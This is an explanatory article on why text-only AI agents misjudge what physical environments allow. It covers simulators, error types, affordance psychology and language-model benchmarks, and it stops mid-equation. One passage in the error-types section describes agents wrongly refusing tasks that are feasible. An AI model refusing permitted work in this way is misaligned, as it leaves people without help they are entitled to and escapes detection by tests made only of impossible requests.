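# How agents acting only through text misjudge what their physical environment permits

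## How an agent acts on the physical world through text

A language model is a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of it. Since about 2022, engineers have also used such models to choose actions, such as which drawer a household robot should open or how a person should make a repair. In many of these uses the model is a *text-only agent*, meaning that it receives only text descriptions of its surroundings and acts only by writing text. An *executor*, which may be a simulator, a robot's control software or a person, carries out what the agent writes.

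Text-only agents often choose actions that their environment does not permit. They plan to use a knife the kitchen does not have, or to pick up a cup with a hand already holding a plate. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines embodied reasoning as reasoning that depends on physical interaction with an environment and on real-time feedback. A text-only agent relies on an executor to carry out its actions, and its only feedback is the text the executor returns.

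### The loop

The model receives an instruction ("put a pillow in the armchair") and a scene description, which is a text list of the objects present, their locations and their states. The model writes one action, and the executor tries it. A line of text may then come back, which the model reads along with everything before it and then writes the next action.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) implements this loop as a text game. The opening text puts the agent in the middle of a room and lists the furniture. If the agent walks to the fridge, it reads that the fridge is closed, and it can read the contents only after opening the door. A successful action produces a confirming sentence, but an action that fails or changes nothing produces only "Nothing happens", whatever the reason. Shridhar and colleagues' own agent, a small network trained on the game, tended to get stuck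 after a failure and repeat the same wrong action, so their software then tried up to five of the agent's other candidate wordings until one succeeded.

Researchers still use the game with current language models. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) prompts the model to act as a home robot with ten skills (go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean, look) and to reply only with a skill.

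Some systems omit the last part of the loop. The model writes the entire plan before anything moves, and the executor then carries it out without returning any text. A wrong assumption at the start is likely to spoil the rest of the plan because the model gets no feedback that could correct it.

### Three kinds of executor

In a simulated household, the world is a list of facts in a computer's memory. One ALFWorld state consists of four facts: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave is openable. The action "open microwave" replaces "closed" with "open" and leaves the other facts unchanged. The simulator determines the result of an action exactly, but only within its rules, so food never spoils if no rule covers spoilage.

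Four simulators recur in the research:

- Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017), in *AI2-THOR*, simulate 120 near-photorealistic rooms whose objects an agent can open, slice or switch on.
- Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), in *VirtualHome*, simulate furnished homes in which human characters act out chores written as short programs.
- ALFWorld simulates six types of household task twice over, as a text game and in AI2-THOR's 3D rooms.
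- *BEHAVIOR* (2021) simulates 100 everyday household activities with realistic physics, and *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) extends the set to 1,000 and adds fluids, flexible materials and mixing.

When an agent controls a robot, the model's text passes to control software, which must check the physical conditions itself. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) includes the code for one command, "pick", on a robot whose planner is a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text). The software first checks that the gripper is empty. It then uses the camera image and a depth reading to find the object at the point the model chose, and checks that the object is graspable and within reach before computing a grip and trying it. If a check fails, the software ends the attempt and returns a written reason, such as "gripper_not_empty" or "no_object_at_point". These reasons are much more useful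 to a planner than "Nothing happens", but they are incomplete because the software stops at the first failed check. If the model asks for a distant cup while the gripper is full, the software reports only the full gripper, and the model has to ask again to find out that the cup is too far away.

A planner that takes only text needs another component to describe the room to it. Shridhar and colleagues connected their text agent to an image detector, which produced sentences such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1", and to a controller, which turned written actions into movements. The detector recognised 73 classes of object, so the descriptions could not mention anything else. The agent completed 35% of tasks in the text game and 10% in the 3D rooms through the detector and controller, in both cases in rooms it had not met in training. With perfect detection and a controller that jumped straight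 to each location, it completed 26%. The agent was a small network far weaker than a current language model, so these rates mean little now. The gaps between them are more informative, because roughly two thirds of the loss between the text game and the 3D rooms came from seeing and moving, which the text agent did not do.

A chat assistant advising a person has the loosest feedback loop. Its only description of the scene is what the person typed, the person carries out the advice, and a result comes back only if they write again. People also repair instructions as they follow them. Puig and colleagues point out that telling someone to switch on the television and watch it from the sofa leaves out picking up the remote and sitting down. They asked crowd workers to turn such descriptions into programs that included every step. Raters judged a sample of 100 programs and found that 64% were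 complete, 28% lacked minor steps and 8% lacked important ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. People fill gaps like these without noticing, so they probably hide many of an assistant's mistakes too. They are less able to correct advice that is wrong as a whole. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash round the corner, and the assistant recommends walking because it is close, the person who follows the advice arrives without the car.

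### What an action needs

An *affordance* is an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular body. The idea comes from the psychologist James Gibson. Software has to break this idea into parts it can check, usually properties, states, preconditions and effects.

An object's *properties* are fixed, while its *states* can change. AI2-THOR's documentation pairs the property "openable", which a fridge always has, with the state "isOpen", which is true only while the door is open. A sofa is "moveable" but not "pickupable", so an agent can push it but never hold it. Some states change only once, so a sliced loaf or a cooked potato stays that way until someone resets the scene. The agent also has a state, mainly its location and what it is holding.

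A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before an action can go ahead, and an *effect* is a change that the action brings about. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, a benchmark of cooking plans, define the action "grab" as follows:

- Arguments: one object.
- Preconditions: the agent's hands are empty; the object is grabbable.
- Effect: the agent is holding the object.

The two preconditions require different abilities. A model can usually tell whether an object is grabbable from general knowledge about things like eggs and ovens. General knowledge doesn't help it tell whether the agent's hands are empty, because that depends on what the agent did earlier, possibly several steps ago.

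Other rule sets are stricter. In *MemCompiler* (2026), the robot must also be close to the object, and the object must not be inside a closed receptacle. According to AI2-THOR's *interactive physics* documentation, a pickup also fails if the object would intersect its surroundings once in the hand. Because the word "grab" is the same in every case, an agent that has seen it under one set of rules may well be wrong about when it works under another.

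Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, write the rules of a simulated home as a function $M$ that takes the current state and an action to the next state:

$s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$

A plan $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$ runs to the end only if every state $s_t$ satisfies the preconditions of the action $a_t$. So the agent has to check each action against the state that the earlier actions have produced, because the original scene description is enough to check only the first.

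### A plan that fails at the fridge

Take a kitchen with a carton of milk on the table and a closed fridge across the room. The agent can hold one object. The instruction is to put the milk in the fridge, and the rules are those of *ViPlan* (2025), under which opening a container requires that the agent hold nothing. A model writes six steps:

| Step | Action | In the hand afterwards | Fridge afterwards | Result |
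|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk to the table | nothing | closed | works |
| 2 | Grab the milk | milk | closed | works |
| 3 | Walk to the fridge | milk | closed | works |
| 4 | Open the fridge | milk | closed | fails: the hand is full |
| 5 | Put the milk in the fridge | milk | closed | fails: the fridge is closed |
| 6 | Close the fridge | milk | closed | fails: it is closed already |

The only wrong decision was when to open the door, and it makes the last two steps fail. An agent that gets a result after each step could put the milk down, open the door and pick the milk up again. An agent that had to write the whole plan in advance would have to anticipate the problem and open the fridge before fetching the milk, which would require an extra walk.

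The six steps look correct on paper, and most people would follow them without trouble because they have a second hand. The agent also has two hands in the rules that Li and colleagues wrote for BEHAVIOR, where opening requires only that one hand be empty, so the same six steps succeed. Nobody can tell from the text of the plan whether it is feasible without knowing which body will carry it out.

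### Kinds of error

An agent that tries to open the fridge with a full hand exceeds a *limit of its body*. The obstacle is a fact about the agent, which a scene description may not mention, rather than a problem with the milk, the fridge or the instruction to open it.

Small changes to the plan produce other errors. If the plan ended with "put the milk in the cool box" and the kitchen had no cool box, it would contain a *hallucinated object*, meaning an object absent from the scene the agent was given. Some simulators can't detect this mistake. Before running a program, Puig and colleagues' software added any object the program mentioned that was missing from the home, so it would have added the cool box.

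An agent that tries to put the milk inside a cutting board has chosen an *unsuitable object*. The board exists, but it is not a container, and no earlier step could have made it one. In a *wrong state* error, the object is suitable but its present condition rules out the action, as when an agent tries to put the milk into a closed fridge or open a fridge that is already open. Even an agent that sees well can make this second error. Kolve and colleagues describe a sponge behind a glass shower door. Their simulator reports the sponge as visible, but any attempt to use it returns an error.

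If the instruction is shortened to "put the milk away", a plan that ends with the milk in a cupboard satisfies the words, and every step can be carried out, but the plan misses the *unstated requirement* that milk has to stay cold. A *hidden constraint* is a physical requirement like this one, which the request leaves out but which determines what action works. Another is that the car has to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues give a milder example, "put the turkey on the table", which any cook takes to mean on a plate.

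*Silent harm* results if the agent opens the fridge at the right moment and puts the milk in but doesn't close the door. The milk is where the agent was told to put it, but the food inside slowly warms.

These errors come to light at different times. An *immediate failure* stops the plan at the step where a precondition is unmet. The hallucinated cool box, the cutting board, the closed fridge and the full hand would all cause immediate failures in a simulator that checks for them. A *latent failure* lets every step run but spoils the result or causes harm later, as the cupboard and the open door do. Lu and colleagues take the term "latent failure" from safety engineering and single out those that no later action can undo. An agent can go back and shut a fridge, but it cannot remove the bacteria from a salad it chopped on a board left unwashed after raw chicken.

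Whether a mistake is immediate or latent depends on what carries out the plan. A simulator with no rule about full hands would run the milk plan to the end and report success. A person would tuck the carton under one arm and continue without reporting a problem. Researchers also classify the same mistake differently. Lu and colleagues place a grab with a full hand under the agent's physical limits, whereas Li and colleagues classify failed steps mainly by what is wrong with the sequence, such as a missing step, an extra step or the wrong order. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the error categories have similar names.

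An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a possible action as impossible. For example, a two-handed robot carrying milk might report that it cannot open the fridge, even though it could use its other hand. Incomplete descriptions can lead to this error. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has to find an apple, and the only apple is in the closed fridge. The opening text lists the fridge but no apple, so the agent might wrongly conclude that there is no apple and give up. The object data that AI2-THOR returns after each action are also incomplete, since they leave out everything the agent cannot interact with, including a sticky note in plain view on the fridge door.

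When an agent wrongly refuses a feasible task, no error message appears, because the executor never receives an action to reject. Researchers can detect this error only by giving the agent tasks they know are feasible and counting each refusal as a failure. A test made up entirely of impossible requests would miss it, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

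## How people judge what their surroundings let them do

People rarely make the mistake in the milk plan, because they notice that a hand is full before they reach for a door. The psychologist James Gibson wanted to explain how people and animals see what they can do. He coined the word "affordance" in *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966) and developed the idea in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979).

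### Gibson's account and the arguments over it

Gibson wrote that an affordance "points two ways, to the environment and to the observer". The surface of the same pond affords walking for some insects but not for a human. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, give the example of stairs, where people see whether they can step onto a step rather than its height in centimetres.

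Gibson held that people can pick up affordances directly from the pattern of light reaching their eyes, without inference or stored knowledge. Surfaces reflect light differently, so the pattern depends on the layout of the surroundings and where the observer stands, and it changes as the observer moves. In thick fog, light still reaches the eye but has no pattern, so a person sees nothing to act on. A text-only agent receives no such pattern, so if Gibson was right, a written description has to provide something else in its place.

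The word "affordance" changed its meaning when it reached design, where Donald Norman's *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) made it popular. Norman was concerned with the actions that an object appears to offer. A door that opens only when pushed affords pushing in Gibson's sense, even if its large handle leads people to pull. Norman later complained that designers claimed to have "added an affordance" when they had only drawn something on a screen that suggests an action, and he introduced the word "signifier" for such cues. A noun in a scene description works rather like a signifier. "Chair" suggests sitting because people usually sit on chairs, but a reader can't tell from the word whether a particular chair would hold a particular person.

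Gibson's followers also disagree about what an affordance is. Michael Turvey treats affordances as properties of the environment, specifically dispositions. Just as salt is disposed to dissolve in water, a step is disposed to be climbed by an animal with the matching ability. Anthony Chemero objects that a disposition always shows itself in the right circumstances, whereas a person can trip on a stair well within their ability. He places affordances in the relation between the animal and its environment. Lobo and colleagues see a problem with this too, because Chemero's account brings in standards of success and failure, which fit badly with Gibson's view that natural laws connect the light to the affordance.

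The dispute matters less than it might seem for writing scene descriptions, since both accounts need a body as well as an object. AI2-THOR's label "pickupable" describes only the object, which works as long as the same body does all the picking up.

### Steps and doorways

Warren (1984), in *Perceiving affordances*, showed steps of different heights to a short group and a tall group of people and asked which steps they could climb. The height that people judged climbable half the time was greater for the tall group, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided that height by leg length. People judged a step climbable if it was lower than about 0.88 of their leg length.

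Warren could also predict the limit from the mechanics of the leg:

$R_c = L + L_u - L_l$

Here $R_c$ is the critical step height, $L$ the leg length, $L_u$ the length of the upper leg and $L_l$ the length of the lower leg. The formula describes someone standing on one straight leg with the other foot on the step and that knee fully bent. If the leg is 75 cm long, with an upper part of 33 cm and a lower part of 42 cm, the raised knee is 42 cm above the step. The thigh folds back down 33 cm, so the hip is 9 cm above the step. The standing leg holds the hip 75 cm above the floor, so the step can be at most 66 cm high, or 0.88 times the leg length.

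A 70 cm step is too high for a person with 75 cm legs, because the ratio of step height to leg length is 70/75, or 0.93. For someone with 90 cm legs, the ratio is 70/90, or 0.78, and the step is well under their limit of about 79 cm. Anyone whose legs are longer than about 80 cm should judge the step climbable. The person with shorter legs could still get up by using their hands or a knee, but that is a different action with a different limit. These figures also depend on how Warren measured leg length, which was to subtract each person's sitting height from their standing height, according to OUHSC's *Climbability*.

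Warren and Whang (1987) found a similar ratio for doorways. People turned their shoulders to go through any opening narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. At a 55 cm opening, a person with 40 cm shoulders (a ratio of 1.38) would walk straight through, and a person with 50 cm shoulders (1.1) would turn. The ratio includes a safety margin, since shoulders fit through much narrower openings.

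A single critical ratio is a simplification, however, because people do not succeed or fail in the same way every time. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, recorded how often two people got through doorways of various widths without turning, and fitted a curve to each person's results:

$P(w) = \Phi\left(\frac{w - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$

$P(w)$ is the chance of success at width $w$, $\mu$ is the width at which the person succeeds half the time, $\sigma$ sets how gradually success gives way to failure, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a narrow-shouldered woman $\mu$ was 46.6 cm, and for a broad-shouldered man it was 55.2 cm. By these curves, she is almost certain to get through a 50 cm doorway and he is almost certain to fail. At 55 cm he would get through on some attempts and not on others, so neither "possible"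 nor "impossible" is accurate for him.

Body measurements don't fully determine what a person can do. Franchak and Adolph followed a pregnant woman who squeezed through doorways narrower than her torso, because bodies compress. They also pooled results from 178 infants walking down slopes and found that walking experience was a better predictor than age of the steepest slope an infant could manage. In old age, leg length alone no longer predicts the highest stair a person can climb, because leg strength declines.

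Franchak and Adolph report in another paper from 2014 that adults can nonetheless tell whether they will squeeze through an opening to within 2 cm of their real limit. They also adjust their judgments when they wear platform shoes, large helmets or bulky gloves. People evidently keep track of their body's current dimensions, including what they are wearing.

### Infants at the edge

Infants have to learn what their surroundings let them do, and Karen Adolph's experiments suggest that they learn it separately for each posture. In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), Adolph tested 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap adjustable from 0 to 90 cm. On average they had 104 days of experience sitting but only 45 crawling. Infants who misjudged the gap fell into it and an experimenter caught them, whereas older studies covered the drop with safety glass. Each infant faced the gap both sitting and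 crawling, with a toy on the far side. Adolph first found the widest gap each infant could manage in each posture, which averaged 26.6 cm for sitting and 10.1 cm for crawling, and then offered wider ones.

When sitting, the infants mostly refused gaps that were too wide for them, and fell on 19% of those trials. When crawling, they fell on 61%. Six infants tried every gap while crawling, including the 90 cm one, although they judged gaps accurately when sitting. The infants learned little from falling. When Adolph repeated a gap straight after a fall, they tried it again 88% of the time.

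An infant who was afraid of heights, or who knew that bodies need support, should have been equally careful when sitting and when crawling. Adolph argues that infants learn how far they can sway before they fall, and that this limit differs between postures because the body pivots at the hips when sitting and at the wrists when crawling. In an earlier study, she found that infants learned over weeks of crawling to avoid slopes that were too steep, but when they began to walk, they set off down the same slopes and fell.

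Advice did not make up for the missing experience. In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) had mothers encourage or discourage 30 infants at the top of drop-offs. Experienced crawlers and walkers used their mothers' advice when the height was close to their limit and they could not tell by looking whether they could get down safely. New walkers followed the advice inconsistently, and only at extreme heights. In earlier work that the paper describes, new walkers stepped off a 90 cm drop on half the trials.

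One study found that infants' caution can persist when they change posture. Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2021), in *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking*, tested 25 infants at real and water-filled drops, first as experienced crawlers and again after they had learned to walk. The infants avoided falling at every stage. It is not clear why these results differ from Karasik and colleagues'. A shortage of crawling practice can't be the reason, since Karasik and colleagues' new walkers had crawled for about three and a half months and Burnay and colleagues' infants for about three. Caution may therefore carry over in some conditions, and Adolph's claim that learning is specific to a posture is probably too strong as a general rule. But the behaviour of her nine-month-olds is hard to explain unless judging a gap requires some knowledge of one's own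 current balance.

### Where adults go wrong

Adults make smaller mistakes, which tend to go in predictable directions. In *Reachability and the sense of embodiment in amputees using prostheses*, researchers projected targets onto a table and asked people whether they could reach them. Healthy adults could reach 70.0 cm on average but judged that they could reach 72.5 cm.

The usual explanation for this overestimate of reach is that experimenters hold the torso still, whereas people normally lean forward when they reach. *Perceiving What Is Reachable Depends on Motor Representations* cites supporting experiments in which the overestimate shrank once people could use the torso as well as the arm. If the explanation is right, participants were judging how far they could reach when free to lean.

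Whether people overestimate or underestimate what they can do depends on the task. Bauer, Gölz and colleagues (2025), in *Older adults do not consistently overestimate their action opportunities across different settings*, summarise earlier research in which people tended to overestimate how far they could reach or how high they could step, and to underestimate their ability to fit through an opening. They suggest that the consequences of a mistake explain the difference, because failing to reach a fruit matters less than getting stuck.

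### Body size as a dividing line

Gibson thought that an animal can't do much with an object unless the two are of comparable size. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for such a limit in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* by asking 528 people in China which of 24 objects allowed each of 14 actions, such as sitting or grasping. This gave each object a profile of 14 percentages, one for each action. For example, 88% of people might say that a hammer can be grasped.

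Feng and colleagues sorted the objects into classes by size and compared the profiles of neighbouring classes. Most neighbours had similar profiles, but the correlation fell to about zero between the classes averaging 77 cm and 146 cm. A comparison of individual objects put the boundary at about 104 cm. People mostly chose hand actions, such as holding and throwing, for objects smaller than this, and whole-body actions, such as sitting and standing, for larger ones.

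Other participants imagined being the size of a cat or an elephant while they answered. The boundary moved down for those who imagined being cats and up for those who imagined being elephants, although the upward shift was not statistically significant. Feng and colleagues had excluded 39 of the 139 participants because the height they reported imagining was close to a human's. The shift is hard to reconcile with Gibson's view that people perceive affordances directly, because the only changes in what participants saw were the instructions and a picture of the animal.

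Feng and colleagues also tested language models, using words instead of pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, showed a shallower dip in the same place as people. The dip was statistically significant for GPT-4 and fell just short of significance for GPT-3.5. Two older, smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no clear boundary. Part of that difference may come from the method, because the researchers asked the chat models direct questions but scored the older models on which word they would put in a blank.

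The journal's editors called the findings of Feng and colleagues "valuable" and the evidence "incomplete". In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that the study tested too few objects and actions to support a general principle, and that size might be a proxy for some other property. The same reviewer rejected the claim that body size causes the boundary to move, because different people had imagined the different body sizes, and considered the main conclusions "far beyond the reported data". Reviewers also gave little weight to a brain-scanning experiment with only 12 people and four objects.

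Another reviewer pointed out that most writing about actions describes people of ordinary size, so the models' boundary might only reflect the statistics of their training text. Feng and colleagues largely accepted this, and replied that they wanted to see whether the boundary could appear without bodily experience. The reviewer's explanation implies that a text-only agent may have learned from its training text to assume it has an adult human's body. When Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 what size its body would be, it answered 167.6 cm. That assumption would mislead an agent that controls a small robot.

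### What a description has to include

Warren's ratio is good news for text in one respect. A person at the foot of a step takes in its height and their own legs at once, but the judgment comes down to comparing two lengths, and a sentence can state both. Many descriptions state neither:

| Description | Can the person step up without using their hands? |
|---|---|
| "There is a high step." | Unknown, because "high" has no number and no body |
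| "There is a step 70 cm high." | Unknown, because the leg length is missing |
| "The step is 70 cm high and the visitor's legs are 75 cm long." | Probably not: the ratio is 0.93 |
| "The step is 70 cm high and the visitor's legs are 90 cm long." | Probably: the ratio is 0.78 |
| "The step is 70 cm high, the visitor's legs are 90 cm long, and one knee does not bend." | Probably not, although the ratio is unchanged |

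The last row is needed because a ratio is based on an ordinary body moving in an ordinary way. Strength, balance, practice, posture and any load the person is carrying can all change the answer, and a reader learns about them only if someone writes them down. The infants at the gap had the same arms and the same toy in front of them in both conditions, so a description that gave only the width of the gap and the length of the arm would not have explained why they fell.

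The relevant measurements also change with the action and the body. To show whether a robot can pick up a mug, a description needs the mug's width and the gripper's maximum opening, not the robot's leg length. If the mug is 9 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm, the robot cannot grasp it around the outside, though it might be able to grasp the handle. When the two measurements are nearly equal, a more precise description helps only up to a point, because the same attempt will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

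## What language models learn about physical possibilities from text

A description can give the height of a step and the length of a leg, but the reader still has to know how stepping works. People learn this by climbing and tripping, whereas a language model learns it from what people have written. Since 2000, researchers have run experiments to find out how much a program can learn about physical objects from text.

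### What people write and what they leave out

The *distributional hypothesis* holds that words get their meanings from the contexts in which people use them. "Road" and "street" appear in similar sentences, so a program that tracks which words occur together can treat them as similar without ever seeing a road or a street. These patterns also reflect physical facts. Sentences about drinking glasses mention dropping and breaking, and sentences about towels mention wet hair. A language model learns such patterns because they help it predict words, and in doing so it picks up a good deal of information about what objects are like and what people do with them.

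People's writing is a poor sample of what they know. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers do not explain what is obvious to their listeners. Researchers call the resulting gap in written text *reporting bias*. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, in *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning*, give the example of a chair. People often write about sitting in chairs, but they rarely write that a chair has to be upright before anyone can sit in it, or that its legs point up when its seat points down.

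A model can sometimes infer a use for an object that no text describes by combining facts that people do write down. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, point out that a warm thermos could press the wrinkles out of a skirt, although probably nobody has written about doing so. A model could still work this out if it had learned that a warm thermos resembles an iron in the relevant ways. Researchers prefer to test models on unusual uses of objects because a model could answer questions about ordinary uses from memory.

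### Drying feet with a shirt

This line of work started with a psychology experiment in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000). Its short scenarios each describe a character using an object for some purpose. In one, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and needs to dry off. The next sentence has three versions, in which he dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. A towel is the usual choice, a shirt is odd but would work, and glasses would not work.

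Glenberg and Robertson compared people with Latent Semantic Analysis, a program that gives each word a list of numbers computed from the passages in which it occurs and treats words with similar lists as related. In one story, a man who has been wading barefoot dries his feet with either his shirt or his glasses. They chose the objects so that the program would rate "shirt" and "glasses" as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. People found it "trivially easy" to tell which version made sense. Glenberg and Robertson argued that a program whose symbols are defined only by other symbols cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of a new situation.

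The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The program could not separate the shirt from the glasses because the researchers had picked items on which it would fail. The results show that people use information the program lacked, but a better program might still extract that information from text. Supporters of word-statistics models also objected. *High-Dimensional Memory Models* defends these models as a first approximation to a theory that includes the body, and as a better starting point than theories that don't specify their mechanisms.

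Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment 22 years later with 18 of the scenarios and three neural language models. BERT and RoBERTa each have about 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model sets during training, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Their main measure was *surprisal*:

$s(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$

The surprisal of a word $w$ is $-\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$, where $P(w \mid \text{context})$ is the probability that the model gives to $w$ in that place. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If a model has learned that glasses do not dry feet, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt" in a sentence about drying feet. GPT-3 showed this difference, but the two smaller models did not.

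The researchers then asked how much of people's judgment GPT-3 had captured. They had 123 students rate the scenarios from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible), with each student seeing only one version of each scenario. Whether the object would work accounted for 34% of the variation in the ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal accounted for 13%. Whether the object would work still helped predict the ratings after the researchers controlled for surprisal.

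GPT-3 may have learned more or less than these figures suggest. Surprisal reflects how likely a writer is to use a word, and nobody asked GPT-3 whether a shirt would dry someone's feet, so it may have had information that this measure does not reveal. On the other hand, the scenarios had been in print for two decades. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports that when Glenberg and Jones presented the work at a workshop, participants worried that GPT-3's training text had included the scenarios. Jones replied that there was no way to know.

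An earlier result suggests that the old program lacked information about how objects look and feel. Jones and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Johns and Jones added people's ratings of these properties to the word statistics. The combined program ranked the three kinds of object in the same order as people did, with the usual one first, then the odd one that works, then the useless one. People could evidently express the missing information in a form that a program could use.

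### Sentences, objects and upside-down chairs

*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test on 2,368 pairs, each a sentence and an object mentioned in it. Trained annotators judged whether a person could do each of 15 things with the object, such as lift it, ride it or sit on it. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 41%, compared with 18% for random guessing. One smaller model ranked sitting as the most likely thing to do with table salt, apparently because of the word "table".

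Three untrained people were right in 88% of cases on a sample, but that figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's. Adak and colleagues gave a model credit for a possible action only if it scored that action above every impossible one. ChatGPT answered yes or no, so a single wrong "yes" about an object meant it got no credit for its right ones. ChatGPT also tended to make more mistakes on the actions and objects the annotators disagreed about, so some of its errors probably reflect unclear questions.

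Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy tested language models on the kind of fact that reporting bias should make rare in text. They use the word *habitat* for the position or surroundings an object needs for an action on it to work, such as a chair being upright. They wrote 94 questions about what objects allow and 116 about habitats. In one habitat question, a coffee pot stands upright on a table, and the model must say which way its bottom would face if the pot were rotated 180 degrees.

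The best of their 16 models answered 77% of the affordance questions correctly, compared with 32% for guessing. On the habitat questions the best score was 57%, compared with 48% for guessing. That margin may be luck, because the best of 16 models guessing at random on 116 questions would typically score about 56%. The models did badly on questions that two human annotators answered in full agreement, which fits the idea that text leaves such facts out. However, all the models were openly available, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The researchers also did not prompt them to reason before answering, although such prompting made a large difference in experiments on replacing a missing tool.

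### Replacing a missing tool

*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes a study in which Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children, adults and language models to reach a goal without the usual tool. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works because someone could trace round it, while the ruler is associated with compasses but doesn't help. Adults chose the workable object 95.7% of the time and children 85.2%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4 and 58.9% for GPT-3.5. When asked which object went best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people (83.3% against 84.9%).

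Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. Gjerde and colleagues interpreted the same results differently, pointing out that GPT-4 scored closer to the children than the children did to the adults, and that nobody concluded from the results that children cannot innovate.

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new tasks of this type and made them harder. Each has four options: one object that works but has no connection with the usual tool, two that have a connection but don't work, and one that is irrelevant. In one task the goal is to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mitts:

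| Object | Connection with oven mitts | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Beach towel | None | Yes: it is thick, folds into layers and bends around the tin |
| Saucepan lid | Found in the kitchen | No: it withstands heat, but it is rigid, and a metal lid passes the heat on to the hand |
| Chef's hat | Found in the kitchen | Poorly: it is thin and small |
| Balloon | None | No: it would burst or melt |

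Anyone who chooses by association will pick the lid or the hat. To choose the towel, a person or model has to work out that an oven mitt keeps heat from the hand while letting it grip, then find an object from the beach that does the same. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet chose the lid in 14 of 15 answers. In one of them, it wrote that a lid is made of heat-resistant material and would insulate the hand, which confuses withstanding heat with blocking it. The next version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the towel every time and nearly always suggested folding it.

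In the first experiment, 100 people scored about 86% on average. GPT-4o scored 85% when the prompt told it to evaluate each object separately before choosing (*chain-of-thought prompting*). When it had to name an object and write nothing else, it scored about 12 points less than people. Evaluating the objects one by one probably helps because the model writes out facts that the question omits, such as that towels are thick and can be folded. However, some of the benefit came from having room to write. In a second experiment, the models could answer at any length even without this instruction, and the instruction's advantage for GPT-4o fell to about five points.

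The second experiment also varied the options, with 296 people taking part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, evaluating each object first | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evaluating each object first | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |

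Extra options made the task harder by roughly the same amount for people and these two models. Pictures barely changed the performance of people or GPT-4o but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet much worse, so a model that reasons well about the word "towel" may do worse with a photograph of one.

The GPT models failed one item that 80% of people got right. The task was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the correct choice was a ruler. A blunt ruler can cut a cucumber because the ruler is thin and hard and the cucumber is soft, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mostly chose the vegetable peeler on the grounds that the ruler was too blunt. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this is difficult to learn without having handled such things. This was only one of 20 items, though, and GPT-4o correctly chose a swimming cap to carry water and a wig to sweep a floor.

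These results are evidence against the view that a program trained without a body cannot reason about new uses of objects. They show less about what an agent will do in practice, because each question states that the usual tool is missing and lists a few possible substitutes, one of which works. The car wash question includes no such warning, so the person or model answering has to notice the physical obstacle without help.

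### Comparing models with people in ordinary scenes

An agent usually has to think of the possibilities in a room itself. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compares what people and models write without a list of options. The study collected answers from 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models about 40 photographs of everyday places. The newest of these models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since.

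The 15 tasks fell into five groups: general knowledge, affordances, the senses, feelings and predictions. The three affordance tasks were to list what someone might do in the place, to tell a blind person how to walk through it, and to say where one could sit and why. Each model answered every question 100 times per photograph under each of three sets of prompts.

Most of these questions have no single right answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers resembled people's. Software turned each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the distance between two embeddings shows how much the answers differ. They then calculated a *human-calibrated cosine distance*:

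$\text{HCD} = \frac{d_{HM} - LB}{UB - LB}$

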